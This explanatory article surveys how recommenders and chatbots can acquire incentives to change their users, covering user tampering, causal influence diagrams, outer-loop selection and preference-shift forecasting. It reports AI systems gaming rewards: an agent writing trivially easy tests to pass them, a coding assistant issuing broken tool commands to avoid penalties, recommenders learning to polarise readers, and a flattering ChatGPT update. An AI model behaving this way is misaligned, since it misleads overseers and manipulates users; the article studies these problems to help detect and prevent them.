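Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions to earn more engagement later. They define user tampering as learnable if the system can influence θ and some influence on θ would increase its expected reward. The second condition excludes the variant of the worked example in which polarising the reader doesn't increase expected reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A recommender they trained on simulated users learned to exploit user tampering.

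The definition of exploiting is useful because it compares two policies and doesn't require anyone to say what the system intended. But it can be too broad. Suppose a myopic recommender's record includes what it has already shown. It may learn that people who have seen ten political rants tend to click on an eleventh. If rants had no effect on tastes, the same record would not predict this, and the recommender might choose something else. The definition would count that difference in behaviour as exploiting, although the recommender is only predicting the next click. An assessor who runs this comparison should therefore also check whether the system gives up early clicks to get more later.

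### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

User tampering resembles an older problem in AI safety, reward function tampering, in which a system influences the standard its reward function uses to score outcomes. For example, suppose a cleaning robot learns what counts as tidy from its owner's remarks. If the robot can steer her towards remarks that suggest a low standard, it can earn full reward while leaving the room messy. Her real standard hasn't changed, but the reward depends on the robot's estimate of it, which is now wrong.

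In a media recommender, by contrast, the reward function is explicit and fixed, so a click is worth the same before and after the system has influenced the user. The user's hidden interests θ affect which state comes next, but not how the reward function scores it. The rule that takes the system from one state to the next is called the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as a form of transition tampering. Unlike in the robot case, there may also be no original standard left to recover, because a reader whose tastes have changed may sincerely want the articles she now clicks on.

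Three of the proposed remedies for reward function tampering assume uninformativity, which means that the hidden parameters at one time step don't affect the state at the next. In the recommender's diagram, that would mean deleting the arrow from θ(t) to state(t+1). But the state includes a record of clicks, which inevitably carries information about what the user likes. If the designers removed all such information, the system couldn't learn which recommendations work. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that these three remedies can't be used.

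Another remedy, which doesn't need uninformativity, is to build a model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts, not for the clicks that occur. Everitt and colleagues suggest the same change in their example. Posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, which breaks the causal path from posts to reward through opinions. The model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. One way to get such predictions is to train the model on how people respond to posts shown individually.

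Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory but doubt that anyone knows how to build a good enough model. If a user becomes interested in politics of her own accord, a system that relies on an old model will keep choosing posts to suit her old interests. This makes the service worse but doesn't restore the incentive to change her. Updating the model can restore it. If the designers refit the model to recent clicks every month, the diagram gains a path from posts through influenced opinions to the next model and the rewards it predicts. A system whose horizon extends past the update can then gain by changing the user beforehand. Path-specific objectives, which leave out reward gained through chosen variables, develop the same idea further.

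### A diagram for a chatbot

Suppose developers train a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs up. The decision is the reply, the utility is the thumbs up, and the chatbot observes the conversation so far. The chance nodes should include whether the reply is correct, whether the user believes it is correct, and the user's mood. This gives at least three paths:

- reply → correctness → belief → thumbs up
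- reply → belief → thumbs up
- reply → mood → thumbs up

On the top path, the chatbot gives a correct answer, and the user checks it and is pleased. On the middle path, the chatbot convinces the user whether or not the answer is correct, for example by sounding confident. The user's belief lies on both paths, so the graphical criterion flags it even though the developers want one of them. The reviewer needs to look at whole paths and how much reward each is likely to carry. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it, but a user who asks whether a lump is harmless may have no way to check before she rates the reply, so the middle path matters more in her case.

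There is some evidence for drawing the arrow from belief to rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. In an experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities, and this changed which behaviour the participants preferred. The experiment did not test beliefs about whether a chatbot's answer is true, or beliefs induced by the agent itself, but it does show that ratings depend on what raters believe as well as on what the system did.

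The rating also needs its own node, separate from the one for what the user wants. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that change the preferences people express without changing their underlying goals. A chatbot might similarly raise its rating without changing what the user wants, for example by asking for the rating just after a joke. A diagram that combined the two nodes would make this look like a change in the user's desires.

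Most developers instead use a reward model that predicts ratings, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. A diagram of the chatbot's training alone then has one path, reply → predicted rating. Nobody reads the replies during training, so no path runs through anyone's beliefs and there is formally no incentive to influence them. But if confident answers convinced the people who gave the stored ratings, the reward model will have learned to score confidence highly. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Here the predicted rating is a proxy for the reader's approval, so the reviewer should include the collection of ratings in the diagram. If the developers retrain the reward model on reactions to the released chatbot, there is also a path from its replies, through real users, to later rewards.

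This also weakens the distinction between user tampering and reward tampering. A recommender rewarded for each click has a fixed reward function, but a chatbot's reward model is an estimate learned from people. A chatbot that influences its raters can change both how they react and how the next reward model scores its replies.

The chatbot has an incentive to control something that affects its ratings only if its replies can influence that thing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that some raters' distress could affect their labels, and through them the reward model and the chatbot's replies. The argument is mathematical and its numbers are only illustrative. If working conditions caused the distress, the raters' state would affect the reward, but the diagram would have no path from the chatbot's reply to that state. The raters' state could then have value of control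 without an instrumental control incentive. If the chatbot's replies caused the distress, the diagram would include that path.

### Diagrams of language models since 2023

Carroll and colleagues wrote in their 2023 survey that no existing work applied causal influence diagrams to language models. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used the criterion to analyse a training method for AI agents, including agents built on language models. The method scores each action by the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. According to their analysis, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while an agent trained by the new method has one only on the state and rewards of the current step.

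They tested this on an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash that had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests so it could pass them later. The new method did not, as the diagrams predict.

The method doesn't remove the incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They also note that their method can't solve sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. This is because the whole path from a flattering reply to the rating in the thumbs-up diagram fits within a single step. Their own diagrams have nodes for states, actions and rewards but none for a user's beliefs, so they only partly fill the gap that Carroll and colleagues described.

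*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) instead has a language model draw a causal diagram of its own task and consult it while choosing what to do. This may make the agent more careful, but it doesn't examine the incentives that training gave the model.

### How a diagram can mislead

The naive media diagram made a recommender look safe because it left out the user's interests. The same can happen with chatbots. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a causal graph of a language model that exploits its reward model. In the graph, the response affects surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, and these affect the estimated preference. The graph can represent a model that learns to sound confident because the reward model overvalues confidence, but not one whose confidence convinces people of something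 false, because it has no node for what the reader believes. A reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would solve only the first problem.

Only a missing path proves anything about incentives, so the arrows a reviewer leaves out need more justification than the ones drawn. An arrow from posts to opinions is easy to defend because posts might have some effect, whereas omitting it assumes they have none. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the causal structure, but point out that much of it follows from design choices. Developers know what the reward function counts and what the system observes. They know much less about how a feed affects its readers, and the arrows representing those effects matter most here.

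Even a correct diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If changed tastes raised the chance of a second click in the worked example only from 0.6 to 0.65, the polarising item would total 1.15 expected clicks and lose to the balanced one, but the diagram would look the same. Estimating the strength requires experiments or a model of how users change.

The criterion also assumes one system making one decision. For a system that acts many times, the reviewer can hold its other decisions fixed, as in the worked example, or treat its whole policy as a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that holding the others fixed can mislead when they would adapt, while treating the policy as one decision hides which action carries the incentive. They also describe a case the criterion misses, in a common design called actor-critic. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions and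 is scored by another part, the critic, which learns to predict the real reward. In the actor's diagram, the reward is the critic's score, with no path through the outside world. But the critic has learned which actions lead to reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world. A recommender could have the same structure if it chose each post by a learned estimate of the user's engagement over the next month. It would look myopic in its diagram but still learn to build tastes that increase engagement later.

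Choosing the nodes can be difficult too. Carroll and colleagues point out that there may be no clean boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs, or even between the person and the AI system. Someone who starts choosing organic food after a month of videos about pesticides may have new beliefs about health, new tastes, or both. Separate nodes for beliefs and tastes are harmless if the reviewer treats influence on either as a concern. They become a problem if the developers block only the path through tastes, because the system may be able to get the same clicks by changing beliefs. A single broad node for the user's state of mind avoids this, but it also covers the changes a useful product is supposed to make.

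A trained network may also not represent the world using the diagram's variables. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system might influence people through a process that doesn't look like planning to change anyone's mind. Researchers have found some familiar concepts inside networks, including activity patterns that tracked the status of the flag in agents trained to play capture-the-flag, and a representation of the board in a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game. Nobody has shown that a user's beliefs or preferences can be found as cleanly. Such a mismatch matters more for predicting what the system will do than for deciding whether an incentive is present, because the reward depends on how people react, whatever concepts the network uses. A network with no internal variable for "the user's opinion" can still learn that certain posts are followed by more clicks a week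 later, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from the diagram.

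## Finding optimisation that the loss function does not show

Developers may end up with a system that changes its users even when a causal diagram of a single training step correctly shows that the system gains nothing later from changing them now. Developers try several settings, retrain on fresh data and compare versions before a launch. Each of these steps can favour a version that has changed its users, even if the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, counts only the current prediction.

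### Inner and outer loops

Researchers call ordinary training the inner loop and the procedure that chooses among its results the outer loop. The inner loop adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The outer loop usually adjusts hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The interval, T, is the number of inner-loop steps between one outer-loop choice and the next.

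Population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop. It trains many learners side by side and repeats these steps throughout the run:

1. Train every learner for T steps and score it.
2. Overwrite the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters.
3. Change the hyperparameters of all the learners slightly at random.

Krueger and colleagues point out that copying parameters lets the outer loop select a behaviour directly. A plain hyperparameter search can only select settings under which the behaviour tends to appear, and it often does so only once.

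Repeated retraining on a product's own data works differently. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses a process in which developers fit each new model to the data that the previous model produced. If the data don't respond too sharply to the model, the process can settle on a model that is the best one for the users it creates. Some other model might still have a lower error because it would create users who are easier to predict. A later article with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), separates the two ways of lowering the error:

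error on the users the model creates = error on current users + (error on the users it creates − error on current users)

A system can reduce its error by predicting its current users better, which is learning, or by changing its users so that the error falls, which is steering. The news site that drove away its moderates reduced its error entirely by steering, since its error on the original readers stayed the same. Fitting a model to past data aims only at learning, but it can lead to steering if someone compares models after users have reacted to them, or if the data don't separate the effect of the current action from the effects of earlier ones.

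### The prediction test

In each of Krueger and colleagues' two unit tests, a learner can improve its score either in the intended way or by changing the data it will receive next. It fails the test if it improves its score by changing the data.

The supervised test has no inputs. In every round the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, which the environment draws at random from bell curves centred on 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to 0 for one round if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

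The loss is the squared error. If a number has mean 0 and variance v, the expected squared error from predicting p is p² + v. This gives the following errors for a learner that makes the same predictions every round:

| Prediction for y₁ | Prediction for y₂ | Error on y₁ | Error on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
| 0 | Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the loss in this round and removes σ² from the loss in the next, so it lowers the total loss when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the total falls from 2 to 1.25. A recommender makes a similar trade-off if it shows today's reader a slightly worse article that makes tomorrow's readers easier to predict.

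Ordinary training cannot find this trade because its updates do not depend on the next round's y₁. Each update reduces the error in the current round, which on average pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards 0. Population-based training scored each learner on its loss in the last round of the interval. A learner that had predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ one round earlier had an easy y₁ in that last round, so it scored better and the outer loop was more likely to copy it. Learners trained the ordinary way passed the test, while large populations under population-based training often failed it.

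### The prisoner's dilemma test

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the reinforcement learning test, a single learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

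Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next one. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives the higher return when γ is above 1/2. The test sets γ to 0, so a myopic learner should defect, and a learner fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour because it means giving up reward now to improve the learner's later situation, as a recommender does when it builds a user's taste for something.

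The learner observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Learners almost never showed the hidden incentive when trained without an outer loop, but often did under population-based training, especially with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to cooperate and do exceptionally well, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

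Some learners failed even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop looks no further ahead than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts defecting, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the new copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected in the previous round. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors soon earn −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop replaces them with cooperators. A new defector earns more than the cooperators for one round, but then falls behind them because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, and benefits from having done so.

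Population-based training can reveal the incentive either by rewarding results over a longer period or by picking up this correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous move. To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as the first explanation predicts.

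### How an average can mislead a myopic learner

To test the correlation explanation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no look-ahead and no outer loop. The learner keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but chooses at random 10% of the time.

If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But it tends to repeat its moves, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. An occasional random defection during a run of cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until the learner switches. It then defects several times in a row, earning −1/2 each time, until the average falls and it goes back to cooperating.

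In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, had ten failures. In the failed runs, the average rewards for cooperating and for defecting both stayed near −0.07. Given the reward table, this means that only about 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection, compared with about 57% of defections. The learner was comparing rewards earned after different previous moves, which hid that defecting would have earned 1/2 more after either one.

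The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they depended on an artificial start, in which the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of a bad defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without these two changes, it always learned to defect.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) gives a theory of a similar process between two Q-learners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each learner experiments independently, but their estimates become linked because each one's rewards depend on the other's actions, and they can end up cooperating for long periods. The theory supports the correlation explanation, although it concerns two players and the unit test has only one.

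Click records can mislead a recommender in the same way. Suppose it shows political rants mostly to people who have already watched many of them. The average click rate for rants then partly reflects a taste that earlier rants created, and retraining on that average could reinforce this pattern even without an outer loop. An assessor can look for this by comparing click rates for different items among users with similar histories.

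### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see whether failing the unit tests predicts behaviour in a less artificial setting. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the article type for the top position, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The more that type of reader likes the top article, the more often they return afterwards, and seeing it always increases their interest in similar articles.

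The recommender was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained only to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without population-based training, and used the same random starting points for both conditions. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate. It did not change the hyperparameters, so any difference between the conditions came from the copying.

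With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster. The mix of readers also changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more in total. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically dominated the site.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it finds articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the recommenders under population-based training changed their readers less than the plain ones. The extra change appeared only above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive that the outer loop had revealed. A developer who tested only a small, inaccurate version would have missed the extra change.

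The comparison doesn't fully separate cause from effect, because a shift towards one type of reader itself raises accuracy by making the site easier to predict. The pattern also depended on the reader types starting out roughly equally common and on the mix of readers changing faster than individual interests. Because the simulation makes every recommendation affect readers, it can show that an outer loop increases the change in readers but not how large that change is on a real site.

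### Outer loops in chatbot products

Later evidence from language models comes mainly from accounts of commercial products. The most detailed, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The inner training is close to myopic, since it takes a fixed piece of conversation and optimises only the next reply. But Meta judges each new model, and promising changes to the training method, by a seven-day A/B test that randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one. One such test led Meta to prefer one reinforcement learning algorithm over another.

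The tests measure engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people use the chatbots, and engagement depth, how much they use them if they use them at all. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The winner's conversations with users become training material for the next model, although its parameters don't carry over as they do in population-based training, because each model starts again from the same base, Llama 3.1. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier models.

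The measure of depth would reward a chatbot for driving away light users. If half the users chat for ten minutes a day and half for two, the average is six minutes. If the light users leave, the average rises to ten, though nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall, so reporting both measures guards against this problem. Neither measure can distinguish a user who returns because the conversation has improved from one who has come to depend on it. Nie and colleagues did not report whether users' beliefs or preferences changed, so their results show an outer loop that could favour influence on users, but not whether it did.

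The same tests also revealed a fault in the twelfth version. It had scored unusually well on the reward model that stood in for users' preferences during training, winning 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version on prompts from user conversations. But with real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. An outer loop can therefore correct a model that exploits errors in its reward model, while still selecting for anything that brings people back within the week.

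OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how selection can happen when a company decides which version to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, one candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company released it anyway.

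OpenAI's investigation blamed the flattery on training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. The reward in the inner loop therefore already favoured flattery, and the A/B tests did not create it. The launch decision let it through and may also have favoured it. A company spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible reason to track return visits, but people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

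Launch decisions are a much weaker form of optimisation than training. Choosing one of eight finished versions provides at most three bits of information (three yes-or-no answers) and can only keep a behaviour that some version already has. The effect can build up if developers repeat the choice many times and train each new version on data from the previous version's users.

A rule for discarding training data can create an incentive that doesn't appear in the loss function. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant that Cursor updates from its users' reactions as often as every five hours. The developers originally discarded examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. The assistant learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty.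 It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Neither behaviour changed what users wanted. The developers changed the reward after monitoring showed the rate of edits falling.

### Checking a real pipeline

An assessor should ask who or what selects among versions, on which metric, over what period and on whose data. The answers for three of the systems above are:

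| Question | Simulated news site | Meta's chatbot characters | ChatGPT update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | An algorithm | The company, after an A/B test | The company, after evaluations, A/B tests and a staff review |
| On which metric? | Accuracy of predicted clicks | Breadth and depth of engagement | Intelligence and safety scores, then users' preferences and daily return |
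| Over what period? | Every ten steps | Seven days | Long enough to measure daily return |
| On whose data? | Each learner's own readers | Separate random groups of users | The users who tried each candidate |

The list of selectors should include people and rules that don't appear in the training code, such as a manager who approves launches or a filter that discards some conversations before retraining. The assessor should also ask for the versions that the company rejected. If those were consistently less flattering than the ones it chose, selection may be adding to the flattery.

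Assessors need to choose metrics carefully even when everyone agrees on the goal. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a recommender whose developers want both good recommendations and more users. In the model, the two goals agree in the long run, but an A/B test can show average recommendation quality and the share of users who leave moving in opposite directions. An assessor should therefore check both measures and which users left.

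The length of the test acts as a horizon for the outer loop. In the earlier example of cookery videos and political rants, a recommender that shows cookery would win a test that adds up engagement over two rounds, but one that shows rants would win over four rounds, by 2.6 units to 2.4. If the test counted only the last round, rants would already win at round three, because their weaker start would not count.

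A version can also benefit from being scored on users it has already influenced. If each version keeps its own group of users for a week, its score includes the gains from any change it makes in them. Scoring all versions on new users removes most of that advantage, though a version can still gain from influence that takes effect within the scoring period. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between environments so that they don't benefit from their own earlier actions.

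The developers can then run the two unit tests with their own selection procedure, keeping its interval and number of candidates, and compare the results with and without the outer loop. They also need controls. Krueger and colleagues ran versions of the prisoner's dilemma test in which cooperating either left the immediate reward unchanged or increased it, to help distinguish a real bias towards cooperation from chance or poor optimisation.

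These tests also need many runs. If a procedure fails a third of the time, as Q-learning did, five runs will all pass about 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%. Even a long series of passes applies only to the procedure tested, and a new interval or a larger population could change the result.

The tests are small and date from 2020. One has two numbers to predict and the other has a policy with a single parameter, and in both an action affects only the next step. They don't show how a large language model would behave when influence takes weeks. They also can't detect flattery that earns an immediate thumbs up, because a myopic learner is supposed to pursue immediate reward. A recommender that passes may still change its users as a side effect, as the plain recommenders did on the simulated news site. Developers need data on how a particular product's users respond to what it shows them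 to find out how much it would change them.

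## Predicting how a recommender would change its users

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose using records a company already holds to predict how a new recommender would change its users. This lets developers estimate the change before the recommender affects anyone. They train a model of how users' preferences change, simulate the same users with the new recommender, and compare the result with a baseline, such as how those preferences would have developed with a random feed.

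### The hidden state and the choice model

A recommender's records contain the lists of items it showed, called slates, and what each user chose from them, but not the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore model each user as having a hidden internal state, which includes their current preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect to see next. At each step, the recommender shows a slate, the user picks an item, and the user's state changes depending on the slate and the previous state.

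Working back from choices to preferences requires a choice model, a rule for how people with given preferences choose from a slate. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, the conditional logit model. The probability of choosing an item x is proportional to

e^(β · u·x)

where u·x is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value most. Suppose a slate contains a documentary worth 0.9 to a viewer and a comedy worth 0.4. With β at 1, she picks the documentary 62% of the time. With β at 4, she picks it 88% of the time, although she likes both items exactly as much as before.

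Without an assumption of this kind, too many explanations fit the same clicks. A viewer who often clicks on political rants may like them, or she may click carelessly. The method still assumes less than earlier simulations of preference change, whose designers also had to write the rules for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues learn those rules from the data.

They do this with a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. The network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model turns that distribution into a probability for each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the items people chose get high probabilities, so the developers never need to observe a preference directly.

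### Simulating the new recommender

The trained network can then stand in for the users. For each user, the simulation starts from their real history and repeats these steps:

1. The network predicts the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender produces a slate from the same history.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the probabilities that the predicted preferences imply for that slate.
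4. The slate and the choice join the history.

Each simulated choice is partly random, so the developers run the loop many times and average the predicted preferences at each step. They also average over users to predict the overall trend that the new recommender would produce.

This forecast starts from the users as they are now, and the current recommender may already have pushed some of them to an extreme. A new recommender that merely kept them there would look harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second procedure, which uses all of a user's later behaviour to estimate their initial preferences, and then simulates the new recommender from that point. In their tests it was less accurate than the first procedure, probably because it depends on an estimated starting point and has to predict the effects of recommenders that aren't in the data.

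### Measuring the distance from a reference course

The developers need a baseline to judge whether a predicted change is large. Carroll and colleagues use two, which they present as rough substitutes for a full account of acceptable change. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user's preferences would have changed if the recommender had picked items at random.

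Their distance formula compares how much the user values the chosen items under two sets of preferences:

D = Σ E[x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·u_ref(t)]

Here x(t) is the item the user chooses at step t with the new recommender, u(t) is their preferences at that step, u_ref(t) is the preferences they would have had on the reference course, and E is the expected value. The sum is over all steps.

Suppose a man's feed gradually gives him a taste for political rants. At each of ten steps he chooses a rant worth 0.9 to him, which would have been worth 0.6 if his tastes had followed the reference course. The distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3. If the rants would also have been worth 0.9 to him on the reference course, the distance would be 0, however many he watched.

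The formula counts only changes that affect the value of the items he chooses. If the same feed also made him lose interest in opera but never showed him any, that loss would add nothing to the distance. The distance is negative when the items suit the reference preferences better than the current ones. It is most useful as a warning that a recommender's success depends on tastes its users wouldn't otherwise have. In their 2023 survey, Carroll and colleagues warn against treating every significant change in preferences as manipulation, so a large distance is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation.

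### Results with long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of real people's preferences against the truth. They represented each preference as an angle on a circle. The users' preferences started around 130 degrees, and users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, especially 270. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it had an incentive to move them there. Preferences changed according to a theory from economics in which people drift towards tastes that their feed will make easy to satisfy.

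The researchers trained three recommenders: a myopic one (discount factor γ = 0), a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99), and a long-horizon one with a penalty for moving users away from the two references. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users' histories. The last column applies the distance formula to the published figures, with the random feed as the reference.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items under initial preferences | Value of the same items under natural preferences | Sum of the three | Distance from the natural course |
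|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.58 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 0.71 |

Carroll and colleagues report that, on the sum of the three measures, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. On engagement alone the order is reversed, and the long-horizon recommender beats the myopic one by 31%. A company that looked only at engagement would have released the recommender that changed its users most. By the end, the items that recommender showed had negative value when judged by the preferences its users would otherwise have had.

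The penalised recommender's win is less informative, because its training reward was the same sum, with equal weight on each part. Still, it avoided most of the shift with only slightly less engagement than the myopic recommender, 5.28 against 5.71.

The myopic recommender also moved its users, more than two fifths as far as the long-horizon recommender did. It moved them in the same direction, away from where a random feed would have taken them, although it had no incentive to do so. Developers who shorten a recommender's horizon should therefore still measure its effect on users.

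### How far to trust the estimates

These results used exact knowledge of the simulated users, which a company would not have. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with the network trained only on slates and choices. On histories like those in its training data, the network predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. It also predicted well how a whole population's preferences would drift under a random feed, although the training data contained no purely random recommender.

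The learned model was much less accurate about the long-horizon recommender, which mattered most. That recommender's true distance from the natural course was 8.58, but the distance calculated from the model's figures was only 3.53. For the penalised recommender, the true distance was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. The long-horizon recommender was therefore about twelve times as far from the natural course as the penalised one, but little more than twice as far according to the estimates. A developer who relied on these estimates and set a safety limit of 4 would have approved the long-horizon recommender, even though its true distance was over twice the limit. One likely reason for the error is that a recommender that pushes users somewhere new produces histories unlike any in the data.

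The ranking was more reliable. Carroll and colleagues evaluated four long-horizon recommenders this way, two with the penalty and two without. The learned model correctly scored both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised ones, whose scores were close. The estimates are therefore more useful for choosing between candidates than for certifying that one is safe.

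The data was also unusually favourable. It contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each, half from a recommender that picked at random among many kinds of slate and half from one that was mostly random. A real company's records come from recommenders built to please users, so they contain little evidence of what users do when shown something else. Carroll and colleagues hope that a company's many past recommenders would provide enough variety, but their slates may have been very similar if they all maximised clicks.

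### When the choice model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a faulty choice model, with the wrong values of β in different parts of the circle. With a moderate fault, the predictions stayed close to the exact calculation. As the fault grew, they got worse, and so did predictions of users' choices. Developers can observe choices, so they can try several choice models and keep the one that best predicts choices it wasn't trained on.

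This experiment changed only how consistently people choose. Real choices can also violate the logit formula itself, which implies that the odds between two items don't depend on what else is in the slate. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that can exploit comparison bias, in which people are more likely to pick an item after seeing a similar but worse one beside it. Suppose a recommender learns to place a dull documentary next to each good one, and viewers click on the good ones more often. A logit model can't represent the effect of the dull documentary, so developers using one would mistake the extra clicks for a growing taste for documentaries.

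One response is to learn the choice model from the data too. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) does this while also estimating preferences. In its tests on artificial data, existing methods recovered preferences accurately only when their assumed choice model was correct, while the new method worked whichever model had produced the data. *Mirroring Users* (2025) instead fine-tunes a language model to match which items real people pick from the lists they see. This avoids a fixed formula, but a model that predicts choices directly doesn't separate preferences from other causes of a click. The distance formula can't be applied without those preferences.

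### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simpler simulation to show how a recommender could come to give up clicks in order to change its users. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The simulation describes each user by three click probabilities, one for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1.

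The simulation has one rule for how opinions change. When left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on 2018 research by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, but didn't try to model the process in detail.

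The recommender never sees the three probabilities. It sees only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked. The researchers trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, on five users who ranged from strong left to strong right. They then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users it followed a clear pattern:

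- For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them.
- In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the simulation's rule doesn't affect, it simply recommended what the user already liked.

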